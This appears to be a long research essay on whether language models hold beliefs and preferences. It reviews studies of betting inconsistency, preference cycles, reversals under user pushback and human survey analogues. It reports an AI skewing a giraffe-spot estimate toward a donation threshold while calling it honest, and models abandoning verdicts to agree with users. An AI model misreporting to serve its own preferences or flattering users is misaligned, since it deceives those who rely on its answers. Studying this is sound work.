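In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They obtained each model's probability either by asking for a number or by using the probabilities of the tokens "T" and "F". They then told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet.

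Suppose a model gives an event a probability *p* of 0.6 and the market's probability *m* is 0.4. A ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 40 cents and is worth 60 cents by the model's own estimate, so the model should buy. If its goal is to maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth, which penalises large losses heavily, it should stake

(*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) = 0.2 / 0.6

or a third of its money.

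The models often got even the direction of their bets wrong. Each model bet in the direction its probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so they understood the task. The directions of their bets also stayed fairly consistent when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising expected wealth to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, with a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.90 between the two.

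The models learned the market's probability only when they were betting, and they might reasonably have moved their estimates towards it. That would justify a smaller bet but not a bet on the other side, since a model that moved from 0.6 towards a price of 0.4 would still have an estimate above the price. A match rate below half is worse than chance, which suggests a systematic error. The models may have backed whichever outcome seemed more likely, even when it was overpriced. For example, a model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet against it if the market's probability is 90%.

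The way the probabilities were elicited may also have caused some of the inconsistencies. A forced choice between "T" and "F" is prone to the label and agreement biases that distort other fixed-format answers, and Pal and colleagues acknowledge that better ways of measuring confidence might remove some of the inconsistencies. The models are also old, and the newest is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The same study tested whether models defended their confident answers more than their doubtful ones when a user challenged them. On a scale where +1 means that greater confidence always made a model more likely to keep its answer and −1 means the reverse, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. But one of Llama 3.1 8B's scores, on a set of short factual questions, was −0.89, meaning that it gave up its answers more readily the more confident it was. Models were usually more likely to keep answers they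 were confident in, but a tester can't assume this for a new model or subject.

### Working harder for a preferred outcome

People usually make some effort to get what they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same for the outcomes they prefer in paired choices. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to build a utility scale for each of seven models, covering outcomes such as saving lives or enacting policies. The scales predicted about 94% of the choices that were not used to build them.

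The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for writing competitions. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own scale. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

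| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "You are a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent for the task) | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference, and any average effect is likely to be small (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The other comparisons show that the models could write better than they did by default and that the judges could detect the improvement. The results for harmful outcomes, which included funding bioweapons, also show that the models didn't ignore what the sponsor would pay for.

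*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about this experiment, argues that we should assume these models have no desires unless there is evidence that they do. One reader objected that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful outcomes did affect the writing, even though they were presented in the same kind of prompt, and that models rarely expressed this suspicion when they reasoned before answering.

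A more serious difficulty is that developers train assistants to do good work whatever it is for. A translator who cares more about pandas than cockroaches may translate equally well for charities that protect either. The appeal for effort worked, but it came from the user, and assistants learn to follow users' instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these preferences don't act as incentives for better writing, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. The post also mentions a possible exception, in which the preferred side won more often where the difference in utility was greatest, apparently because models wrote worse entries for policies they ranked very low.

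In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), five models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks. The ratings correlated at 0.31 to 0.44 with another model's ratings of the effort in their work, and they predicted which of two tasks a model would choose. These findings seem to contradict Zhou and Ackerman's result, but the tasks ranged from explaining code to counting to a billion, and a model may report low motivation for work it predicts it will do badly. When the researchers kept the task the same and tried to raise motivation, for example by promising $1,000, the models reported more motivation but didn't consistently do better work, which agrees with Zhou and Ackerman's result.

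Newer models provide some evidence on the other side. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told three models to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts before each model gave up. The number of attempts for each recipient correlated with how much the model said it would like a donation to go to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were only about 15 recipients, so the two lower correlations could be due to chance.

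In another test, users asked models to pick one of two leisure activities completely at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to choose the activities they had rated higher in separate conversations. In these models, stated preferences affected actions even though the users had asked for a random choice.

A model's actions can also reveal a preference that its statements contradict. Betley and colleagues asked for an estimate of the total number of spots on all living giraffes and added that an estimate below 40 million would send a donation to a good cause instead of a bad one. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest.

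These results don't directly contradict Zhou and Ackerman's, because the models and tasks were different. A preference may affect how long a model persists, or which of several defensible numbers it chooses, without improving its essays. Preferences can also predict actions poorly in other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to preference questions and used them to predict the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the models' own payoffs.

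### When words, representations and actions disagree

These kinds of evidence count differently under the three accounts of belief. Suppose an assistant has withdrawn its verdict that pouring the water was acceptable, and a tester has checked its internal activity and its later advice on cleaning wounds.

| What the tester finds | Interpretationism | Dispositionalism | Representationalism |
|---|---|---|---|
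| Only the words changed | The assistant probably kept its view and wanted to agree with the user | It has most of the pattern of its first view, so this is an in-between case | It kept its view, provided the representation still guides the advice |
| The words and the advice changed, but a probe can still detect the first verdict | It changed its view | It changed its view, if the new pattern is broad and lasts | It changed its view, unless the old representation still does the work of a belief |
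| Words, advice and representation all still fit the first verdict, despite a brief concession | It kept its view | It kept its view | It kept its view |

The second row shows why detecting the original answer inside a model isn't enough to establish belief. If Chen and colleagues are right about bare doubt, the attention heads that still encode the correct answer help make the model less likely to give it. A representation that only has this effect is not playing the role of a belief, so even a representationalist would need evidence that it guides something else, such as later advice.

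The betting results fit none of these rows, because the models' words and actions conflicted even though no one had objected. An interpretationist could give the bets more weight because they were consistent with one another, and ascribe whatever probabilities best explain them. A dispositionalist would see another in-between case. A representationalist would ask whether the same internal estimate produced both the stated probability and the bet. For preferences, a model that reliably chooses the pandas but does nothing extra to save them has part of the dispositional pattern of wanting to save them. How much is missing depends on whether it would also persist longer or skew an estimate to save them.

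Words, representations and actions could also agree without the assistant believing what it states. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that people sometimes *accept* a claim, treating it as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. An accepted claim can guide speech and action and fit with other claims, so current probes may not distinguish it from a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by whether they change with the practical stakes, as acceptance does, or with the evidence, as belief does. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend testing behaviour across many settings. A tester could vary how dangerous an infection would be while holding fixed the evidence that the water was clean, then vary the evidence while holding the danger fixed. If the assistant's estimate of the water's cleanliness changed only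 with the danger, it would look more like acceptance than belief.

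## The argument that instability rules out belief and preference

Assistants reverse verdicts when users object, choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, and bet against their own stated probabilities. Someone could conclude that an assistant has no beliefs or preferences at all, that it has none on the topic tested, or only that its statements are poor evidence of what, if anything, it believes or prefers. Each conclusion needs different premises, though people often fail to distinguish them.

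| Conclusion | What the tests must show | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no beliefs or preferences at all | Its answers change for no good reason on most subjects, including settled ones | Nothing so incoherent can have beliefs or preferences |
| It has none on this topic | Its answers on the topic change under harmless variations, and its actions show no steadier pattern | A view has to be steady enough to guide answers and actions through such variations |
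| Its statements are poor evidence of its beliefs and preferences | Its statements depend heavily on things unrelated to the topic, such as the order of the options | Good evidence of a view must depend mainly on the view |

The conclusion about evidence doesn't depend on a theory of what belief is, and it makes the two stronger conclusions harder to support. If an assistant's statements are poor evidence of what it believes, contradictions among them are also poor evidence that it believes nothing. Anyone arguing that a belief is absent therefore has to look at the assistant's advice, actions or internal activity as well.

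### Coherence as a condition of having beliefs

The case for "no beliefs at all" draws on Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from scratch. The interpreter has to find beliefs and desires that make sense of the stranger's behaviour, which is possible only if the stranger is mostly rational and mostly right about the world. Otherwise, any behaviour would fit any beliefs. On this interpretationist view, a system that is too incoherent to interpret has no beliefs.

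In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein describes the most demanding version of the argument. Decision theorists have proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, a single set of probabilities and utilities represents them, and the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected value. On this version, to have beliefs and desires is to have preferences that can be represented this way, so one cycle in a system's preferences could mean it has neither. Goldstein considers this too strong, since people's preferences may contain cycles too. A milder view, which he links to Lewis, requires only that some natural set of probabilities and utilities approximately fits the agent's choices.

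Goldstein allows that an imperfect agent can meet the milder standard by pursuing its goals 95% of the time and choosing at random otherwise, or by pursuing them except where a particular bias interferes. He argues that language models do neither. The token probabilities account for their lapses, so the lapses aren't unexplained noise, and those probabilities explain the outputs better than a hidden tendency to maximise expected value does.

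This last step is doubtful. A full account of somebody's neurons would also explain their choices, without showing that they had no beliefs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Deflating Deflationism* about explanations that appeal to next-token prediction. They add that such explanations fit any output, so they don't predict which one a model will give. Goldstein can answer that regularities underlie the token probabilities. But one of those regularities may be that Claude Sonnet 5 regards rinsing the wound as acceptable, which would have predicted all 21 of its first verdicts.

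Goldstein points out that Schwitzgebel's dispositional account and Fodor's representational account, like interpretationism, require a believer to reason more or less logically. None of these accounts specifies exactly how coherent a believer must be, though Goldstein suggests that behaving as coherently as people do might be enough.

The argument therefore needs evidence that incoherence is widespread, and the evidence suggests that it isn't on settled matters. Recent models gave up the claim that the Earth is round only after long conversations designed to make them do so. Incoherent betting, such as giving an event a 60% probability but turning down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, also seems to be declining. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that such effects are much less common in the most capable models.

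### Belief as probability that stays high

A different argument starts from stability itself. Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, ties rational belief to a probability that stays high as new information arrives. Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, state the rule as follows. Choose a threshold θ of at least 0.5 and below 1. A rational agent believes *A* if and only if

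P(*A* | *B*) > θ

for every *B* that has some probability and that the agent's beliefs don't already rule out. *A* has to be probable now, and it has to remain probable after the agent learns any such *B*.

Suppose two assistants consider what rinsing did to a wound, and θ is 0.8.

| Possibility | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It helped | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| It made no difference | 0.35 | 0.17 |
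| It did harm | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both assistants give a probability of 0.95 to the claim that rinsing did no harm. If they then learn that it didn't help, the first assistant's probability for "no harm" becomes 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88, which is still above the threshold. The second's becomes 0.17/0.22, or about 0.77, which is below it. The first assistant therefore still believes that rinsing did no harm and the second no longer does, although they began equally confident.

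Stability is easier to check when the number of possibilities is finite. A set of possibilities is stable if the total probability outside it is less than (1 − θ)/θ times the smallest probability inside it. Here (1 − θ)/θ is 0.25. The first assistant's set meets this condition because 0.05 is less than 0.25 × 0.35, or 0.0875, but the second's does not because 0.05 is more than 0.25 × 0.17, or 0.0425.

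The theory helps explain why a reversal after bare pushback counts so heavily against belief. A user's disagreement is compatible with the act being acceptable, so an assistant that believed the act was acceptable should still find this probable after the user disagrees. If Sonnet 5's second verdict reflected its probabilities, Sonnet 5 did not believe, in Leitgeb's sense, that the act was acceptable. It might still have held the more cautious view that rinsing is acceptable if the water is clean, which is closer to what it wrote. The theory applies less well to rewording and reordering, because these give the model no new information about the act.

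Even where the test applies, failing it doesn't show that an assistant has no beliefs. The test is for *rational* belief, so a model that fails it could have irrational beliefs. The test is also strict. Douven and Rott report that, with four possibilities and a threshold of 0.8, 99% of randomly chosen sets of probabilities would support at least one belief short of certainty if belief requires only a high probability, but 37% would under Leitgeb's rule. The result also depends on the threshold. If it were lowered to 0.75, the second assistant would count as having the belief.

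Staffel (2016) explains that the theory is appealing because it reconciles the ideas that beliefs should be consistent, that confidence should obey the laws of probability, and that we should believe whatever we are sufficiently confident in. But she argues that rational belief can't be stably high confidence. A less demanding approach is to measure stability by degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models. It also finds that claims with similar support differ systematically in stability, and that these differences are associated with how well the model's behaviour holds up.

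### Cycles and guaranteed losses

Preferences face a similar argument. Goldstein imagines a model that is uncertain how to rank three options and gives these probabilities to the possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

Rankings that put A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do rankings that put B above C and rankings that put C above A. If the program always outputs the more probable answer, the model will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

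A trader can exploit this cycle with a *money pump*. If the model has B, it will pay a small fee to swap it for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It then has B again and has paid three fees.

Goldstein derives a similar result for probabilities. Suppose two events can't both happen, and a model is unsure which of three forecasts to trust.

| Forecast | Model's trust in it | First event | Second event | Either event |
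|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The model gives the most probable answers, 30% and 40%, when asked about each event separately. When asked how likely it is that either event happens, it answers 30%, because two of the forecasts agree on that number and together have a probability of 0.6. A bookmaker can sell it $100 bets on the two events for $30 and $40, and buy from it, for $30, a $100 bet that either happens. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the model loses $40. Averaging the forecasts would give 21% and 25% for the separate events and 46% for either, which add up correctly.

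The examples show that a next-token predictor *can* be exploited, but Goldstein argues that its architecture guarantees that it is exploitable. His argument requires the model's probabilities to stay spread over rival answers. He expects this because training rewards accurate prediction of varied text and discourages extreme predictions. If one ranking had a probability above 0.5, a program that always output the most probable answer would follow that ranking on every pair, so its answers would not form a cycle. Yao and colleagues found that post-training can concentrate probabilities in this way.

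Normal sampling makes some inconsistency inevitable, since even an unlikely ranking will sometimes determine an answer, but the amount of inconsistency still matters. With Goldstein's probabilities, three sampled choices would form a cycle 28% of the time, slightly more often than random choices would. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested formed cycles in fewer than 1% of triples, so they can't have been that undecided about most of the options. Goldstein also accepts that a model can avoid the losses within one conversation, where it has access to its earlier answers and can make later ones consistent with them.

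Exploitability alone also doesn't show that an agent lacks preferences. Someone who pays all three fees may be irrational but still prefer each new option to the last. A cycle is better evidence of a missing preference when the choices behind it are close to even, as they are in Goldstein's example, and even then it is evidence only about those options.

### The robustness strategy

Grzankowski and colleagues examine a more general argument from unstable behaviour, which they call the *robustness strategy*. They reconstruct it roughly like this:

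1. If a model has a certain ability, it should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of this type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They compare it to a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had memorised the answers or cheated. We can apply the argument to opinions by replacing the ability with a belief, and success with giving the answer that the belief supports.

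Their first reply uses Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, what a system is able to do, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. For example, language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", largely because they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and not as separate letters. Their poor performance has more to do with this input than with an inability to count.

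They also point out that people make predictable mistakes without lacking the abilities involved. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah. In the *conjunction fallacy*, people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, but psychologists don't conclude that people can't reason about such probabilities at all.

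These replies are harder to use for opinions. In arithmetic, we know which answers are correct, so we can attribute those to the ability and the wrong ones to something that interfered with it. If an assistant calls an act acceptable in one format and wrong in another, we have no agreed correct answer to show which verdict was the mistake, and a defender of the assistant could choose either one as its real view.

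Testers can also sometimes find the interference without knowing whether the acts in the dilemmas were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to answer "no" across unrelated dilemmas, and this habit almost vanished when the answer options were letters instead of words, so we can treat it as interference. The model's other answers are a better guide to its view because they agree across formats.

No such pattern shows how to interpret a model that blames narrators when told to act as a judge but mostly stops blaming them when they simply share their stories. Its answers in either role could reflect its real view, or it could have no view apart from the role. The distinction between competence and performance helps here only if there is independent evidence that the model has a view the role could distort.

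The reply about human mistakes counts against the claim that an assistant has no beliefs at all, but not against the claim that it has none on a topic where its answers change. If a friend supports a new tax in the morning and opposes it in the afternoon because someone phrased the question differently, we don't conclude that she has no beliefs, though we may well conclude that she has no settled view on the tax.

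Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss how new a test has to be. In an old riddle about a surgeon and a boy, the stock answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Many models gave that answer even after someone had changed the story so that his mother was dead. A model could likewise repeat a familiar verdict on a famous dilemma after a change that should have led to a different verdict, so an unchanged verdict can also mislead testers.

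They call their last difficulty the *specificity problem*. How much instability is compatible with belief depends on how we define belief. Some philosophers include the discomfort people feel when evidence contradicts what they believe, which could exclude language models however stable their answers were. Under a very permissive definition, even a chess computer might count as having beliefs.

### Inconsistent beliefs or no beliefs?

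Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being *irrational* from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms of coherence that apply to them, whereas a toaster is arational because those norms don't apply to it. If the norms apply to a language model, its inconsistency is a fault in its beliefs and doesn't show that it has none.

They think the norms apply to models whose post-training has given them truth as an aim, since contradictory claims can't all be true. The norms don't apply to a model that has only been pre-trained, because much of the text it learns to predict is inconsistent.

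Anyone who uses this reply against the sceptic may be assuming what the sceptic disputes. Hofweber and colleagues start by granting that models have internal states that represent the world, then ask whether those states are beliefs and whether coherence norms apply to them. Someone who follows Davidson won't grant that a very incoherent system has beliefs to which the norms could apply. On that view, a model that gives two contradictory answers might be no more irrational than a library that holds two contradictory books.

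The reply does succeed against a simpler argument, which infers directly from a model's inconsistent answers that it has no beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs are possible, so that inference needs a further premise. Showing that a particular model *has* inconsistent beliefs requires evidence other than the inconsistent answers, such as a representation that guides its advice.

The reply also works better for facts than for opinions, because it relies on training for truth. Raters can't check a verdict on euthanasia as they can check a date, so they may reward balance or tact instead. Preferences aren't meant to be true at all, so a norm against cyclic preferences would need another basis.

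Inconsistent answers are hard to interpret even when they concern facts. Most assistants have been through both kinds of training, so an inconsistent answer may be a failure of rationality or an accurate reflection of inconsistent training text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest distinguishing between these explanations by training models from scratch on text whose consistency the researchers control.

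Their way of measuring how strongly a model believes something has a related problem. They ask whether a claim is the case and define the model's *credence* in it as

P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

where "yes" and "no" stand for all the ways of agreeing and disagreeing. If a model agrees with a probability of 63%, disagrees with 27% and avoids the question with 10%, its credence is 0.7. The definition deliberately allows incoherent credences. But applied to Sonnet 4.5's answers, it would give low credences both to approving of an act and to opposing it, and would treat a habit of writing "no" as a fault in the model's beliefs.

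### Is the only stable state a disposition to agree?

Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to ascribing beliefs and desires to language models. One reply they suggest is that the changing answers come from a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that the assistant doesn't always believe what it writes. A sceptic can use the same idea to argue that the assistant is merely agreeable and has no views of its own on wounds or taxes.

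A tendency to agree with the user would explain why so many assistants supported both sides in the debates that Nogueira and colleagues ran. It doesn't explain why answers change when a tester reorders the options, since the user has given no view to agree with. It also predicts that a model that yields easily to one kind of disagreement should yield easily to others, but Huang and Zhang found no such relationship between yielding to stated opinions and yielding to disputes.

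Agreeableness explains many reversals under pressure, but it doesn't easily explain why models give such consistent verdicts before the user has expressed a view. When narrators on the Reddit forum insisted that they had done nothing wrong, models blamed them slightly more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to disagree with users in debate. Both findings are evidence against the idea that models are guessing what the user wants to hear.

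Even if the sceptic were right about every contested topic, the assistant could still have beliefs. On Stalnaker's definitions, a desire to please works together with beliefs about what would please the user. The sceptic could reply that agreeing is just a habit, like Sonnet 4.5's "no". But to agree with a new user on a new topic, the assistant has to work out what that user thinks, which looks more like having a belief than giving a fixed response does.

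An agreeable assistant could be hiding its view or have no view on the topic. The credence formula can't be used to distinguish these cases because it relies on the model's answers, and Hofweber and colleagues accept that it wouldn't work for a model that lies. The assistant's later advice, for instance on cleaning a cut, is better evidence of whether it has a hidden view.

### Which conclusion survives

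Instability doesn't establish that assistants have no beliefs or preferences. That would follow only if they were incoherent on most subjects, but their failures are concentrated in contested questions, close choices, particular formats and conversations under pressure. A sceptic may still have other reasons to deny that assistants have beliefs, such as a theory on which belief requires consciousness.

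An assistant may still have no view on a particular topic, but testers have to establish this topic by topic. Restrictions on online betting are a plausible example, because most assistants sided with whichever user they were talking to, even when the user simply asked for their opinion. The evidence would be stronger if the assistants' advice and actions varied in the same way, which the debates didn't test.

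The conclusion about evidence holds up best, although it applies to some statements more than others. A single "yes" or "no", or a verdict given after an objection, is weak evidence of a view. The same verdict in many new conversations, across several formats and in the assistant's own words, is much better evidence. When Sonnet 5 called the rinsing wrong, its answer was better evidence of how the user's message affected it than of any view it held on treating wounds.

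## The argument that the states exist but are weak and tied to context

People also contradict themselves in surveys and experiments, but we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs or preferences, and perhaps we shouldn't conclude this about assistants either. An assistant might have a *context-bound state*, a belief-like or preference-like state that guides its behaviour only in some settings or within one conversation. This reading can explain many of the reversals, but it is useful only if some results would count against it.

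### How people do on similar tests

In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), found that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered at random.

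People's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as those in the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second interview should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded that, on each issue, the public consisted mainly of people with a fixed opinion and people who answered at random. This model fitted almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity, where fewer than 20% of the public had a fixed opinion.

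If a share *s* of people never change sides and the rest flip coins, the share who take the same side twice is

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

which equals 0.65, or 13 in 20, when *s* is 0.3. But the figure has another possible explanation. If everyone had a leaning and expressed it about 77% of the time, 65% of people would also take the same side twice. Both explanations even imply that 47.5% of people will take the same side in all three interviews. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a reply to Converse that used the same surveys, rejects the conclusion that most people lacked real attitudes, partly because answers can vary over time without an attitude being absent.

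Assistants are easier to test in this respect because a tester can ask each question many times in new conversations. Suppose each question is asked ten times. An assistant with fixed answers to 30% of the questions that answered the rest by coin flip would give ten identical answers on about 30% of questions. An assistant that gave its preferred answer 77% of the time on every question would do so on only about 8%. The results of the survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues look more like the first case.

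In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) propose that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind. On this account, survey answers fall between fixed opinions and random responses. Suppose someone has six ideas in favour of a policy and four against it, and sides with the majority of the three that come to mind. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind, this person will support the policy 67% of the time. If the question's wording always brings one of the opposing ideas to mind, support falls to 42%. A pollster would see the person's opinion change sides, even though their ten ideas haven't changed. Zaller later acknowledged that his model of public opinion overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape.

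Wording can have a large effect on people's answers. In an American poll that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of respondents thought the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable group thought it should forbid them. Forbidding something and not allowing it amount to the same policy, though "forbid" sounds harsher.

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme. Other students read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and only 22% chose it. Some critics argue that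 readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, in which case the two versions differ in meaning. Testers face the same problem when they write paraphrases for models.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that people can choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they rejected. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 students set a higher price on the riskier gamble in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

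The experiment closest to a pushback test gave people false information about their own answers. In *Lifting The Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) had people fill in a paper survey of moral opinions, then secretly reversed some of the statements they had rated. They then asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and discuss their answers. According to Scientific American, about half of the participants didn't detect the changes, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view on at least one.

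Some participants may have thought they had misread the question the first time, or been too polite to object, but many still gave reasons for a view they had rejected minutes earlier. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma was similarly drawn to an answer it was told was its own. Defending an answer is therefore weak evidence that a person or an assistant already held it.

### Do assistants fail in the same ways?

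These comparisons support the case for weak states only if assistants are inconsistent in roughly the ways people are. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. It altered American poll questions in five ways that change people's answers, such as reversing the options or removing the middle one. It also introduced three kinds of misspelling, which people mostly ignore. Each model answered each version 50 times.

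No model's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on all five changes, and misspellings shifted every model's answers. Post-training with human feedback made the models' shifts less like people's. Compared with the versions that had only pre-training, the Llama 2 chat models were less sensitive to most of the changes that sway people, but where misspellings affected both, the effect was on average 81% larger in the chat models. People are harder to sway when they are confident of their opinions, but in seven of the nine models, Tjuatja and colleagues found no relationship between how much an answer varied on repetition and how far an altered question moved it.

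The comparison is imperfect because the researchers took the human effects from earlier studies and didn't put the altered questions to people. One of their 40 tests of "allow" and "forbid" compares a question about whether voting is a privilege that can be limited with one about whether it is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden. Someone could reasonably answer the two differently. Misspellings may also be a harsher test for models than for people, because a model receives words in chunks, and scrambling a word's letters can replace familiar chunks with unfamiliar ones.

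Newer models seem more like people in how confidence affects their answers. In Huang and Zhang's tests, objections had far more effect on questions where a model's answers were already divided. Newer models also favour the safer gamble more when choosing than when pricing, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did. But they tend towards "no", whereas people tend to agree with survey statements, and some models strongly favour particular answer letters or positions.

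The comparison with humans most supports the weak-state reading when the question is close or the choice is between uncertain rewards, and gives it little support when an arbitrary feature of the format decides the answer. Even in the best cases, it shows only that this kind of inconsistency is compatible with having beliefs. We can treat people's inconsistent survey answers as lapses because a great deal of other evidence shows that they have beliefs, but for assistants that other evidence is part of what is in dispute.

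### Weak, in-between and fragmented states

In every new conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 called the act in the wound story acceptable, then called it wrong after a user mildly disagreed. Philosophers have described several states short of settled belief that might fit an assistant that behaves this way.

The first is a credence, or degree of confidence, with low *resilience*, meaning that new information shifts it easily. Two credences can be equally high but differ in resilience. For example, one person might have seen 19 wounds heal well after rinsing and one heal badly, while another has seen 190 heal well and ten heal badly. Both might be 95% confident that the next rinsed wound will heal well. If each then learns of 20 more bad outcomes, the first person's record becomes 19 out of 40, or 48%, and the second's becomes 190 out of 220, or 86%. Asking either person the same question repeatedly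 beforehand would not have revealed this difference.

An assistant could likewise give one verdict 21 times in 21 and still have a credence that moves easily. But a user's bare disagreement should not count for as much as 20 medical cases. An assistant that gives way to it may instead have a normally resilient credence and give users' opinions far too much weight. A tester can distinguish these explanations by varying the source, because a fragile credence should also move easily in response to information from an encyclopedia or a third party. Shapira and colleagues found something like this on factual questions, where Sonnet 5 gave way to credible sources even more readily than to users. It would be useful to know whether the same holds for its moral verdicts.

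Schwitzgebel's idea of *in-between belief* describes weak states without assigning them a number. In one of his examples, a driver has read that a bridge is closed, and would say so if asked, but absent-mindedly keeps driving towards it. The driver has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the bridge is closed and lacks others. On Schwitzgebel's view, once we have described all these dispositions, there is no further fact about whether the driver "really" believes it. For the assistant, the description might be that it calls the act acceptable when asked neutrally, recommends rinsing cuts with clean water, and disowns the verdict if a user seems to disagree. This would be more useful than saying "it believes the act was acceptable" or "it has no view".

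A third possibility is *fragmentation*, in which a believer has several bodies of information that guide behaviour in different situations. David Lewis gave an example from his life in Princeton. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice the contradiction because each belief served him well enough and he didn't bring all three together.

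Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea by specifying what information a person has available for each task. Many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", yet agree at once that "dreamt" does. Asking only whether they know that "dreamt" ends in "mt" misses this difference between the tasks.

Sommer and Lombrozo, in *Do Whales Have Hair?*, tested whether people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. They asked 500 Americans sets of three related questions, such as whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers when the general question came last, compared with 8% when it came first. Participants then saw their three answers together and could revise them. Those who had been inconsistent were much more likely to do so, and about 70% of all revisions were to an answer that had caused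 an inconsistency. Nobody can check all their beliefs against one another, so some will be inconsistent until a question brings them together. Sommer and Lombrozo therefore don't think the inconsistency requires separate compartments in memory.

Fragmentation explains some of the assistants' inconsistencies better than others. A model that blames narrators when told to act as a judge, but goes easier on them when they share their story, may be drawing on different information for judging and for giving advice. The explanation is much less convincing for the wound story, because the assistant's first answer and the original story were both in the text it was processing when it reversed its verdict. A failure to bring the relevant information together can't easily explain a contradiction between two statements a few lines apart.

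These readings lead to different predictions:

| Reading of the reversal | What a tester should find |
|---|---|
| Low resilience | New information moves the verdict easily, whoever supplies it |
| In-between belief | The same mixture of verdicts, advice and inferences appears in repeated tests |
| Fragmentation | Different tasks reliably produce different answers, and the conflict shrinks when both answers appear together |
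| No view on the topic | Once the tester allows for format and for what the user thinks, nothing steady remains |

A model could also meet a weaker condition than any of these. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that it could have internal representations of the world even if its behaviour were too disorganised for it to count as having beliefs and desires. An assistant with no view on whether the narrator acted wrongly might still represent facts about wounds, water and bacteria.

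### When inconsistency is reasonable

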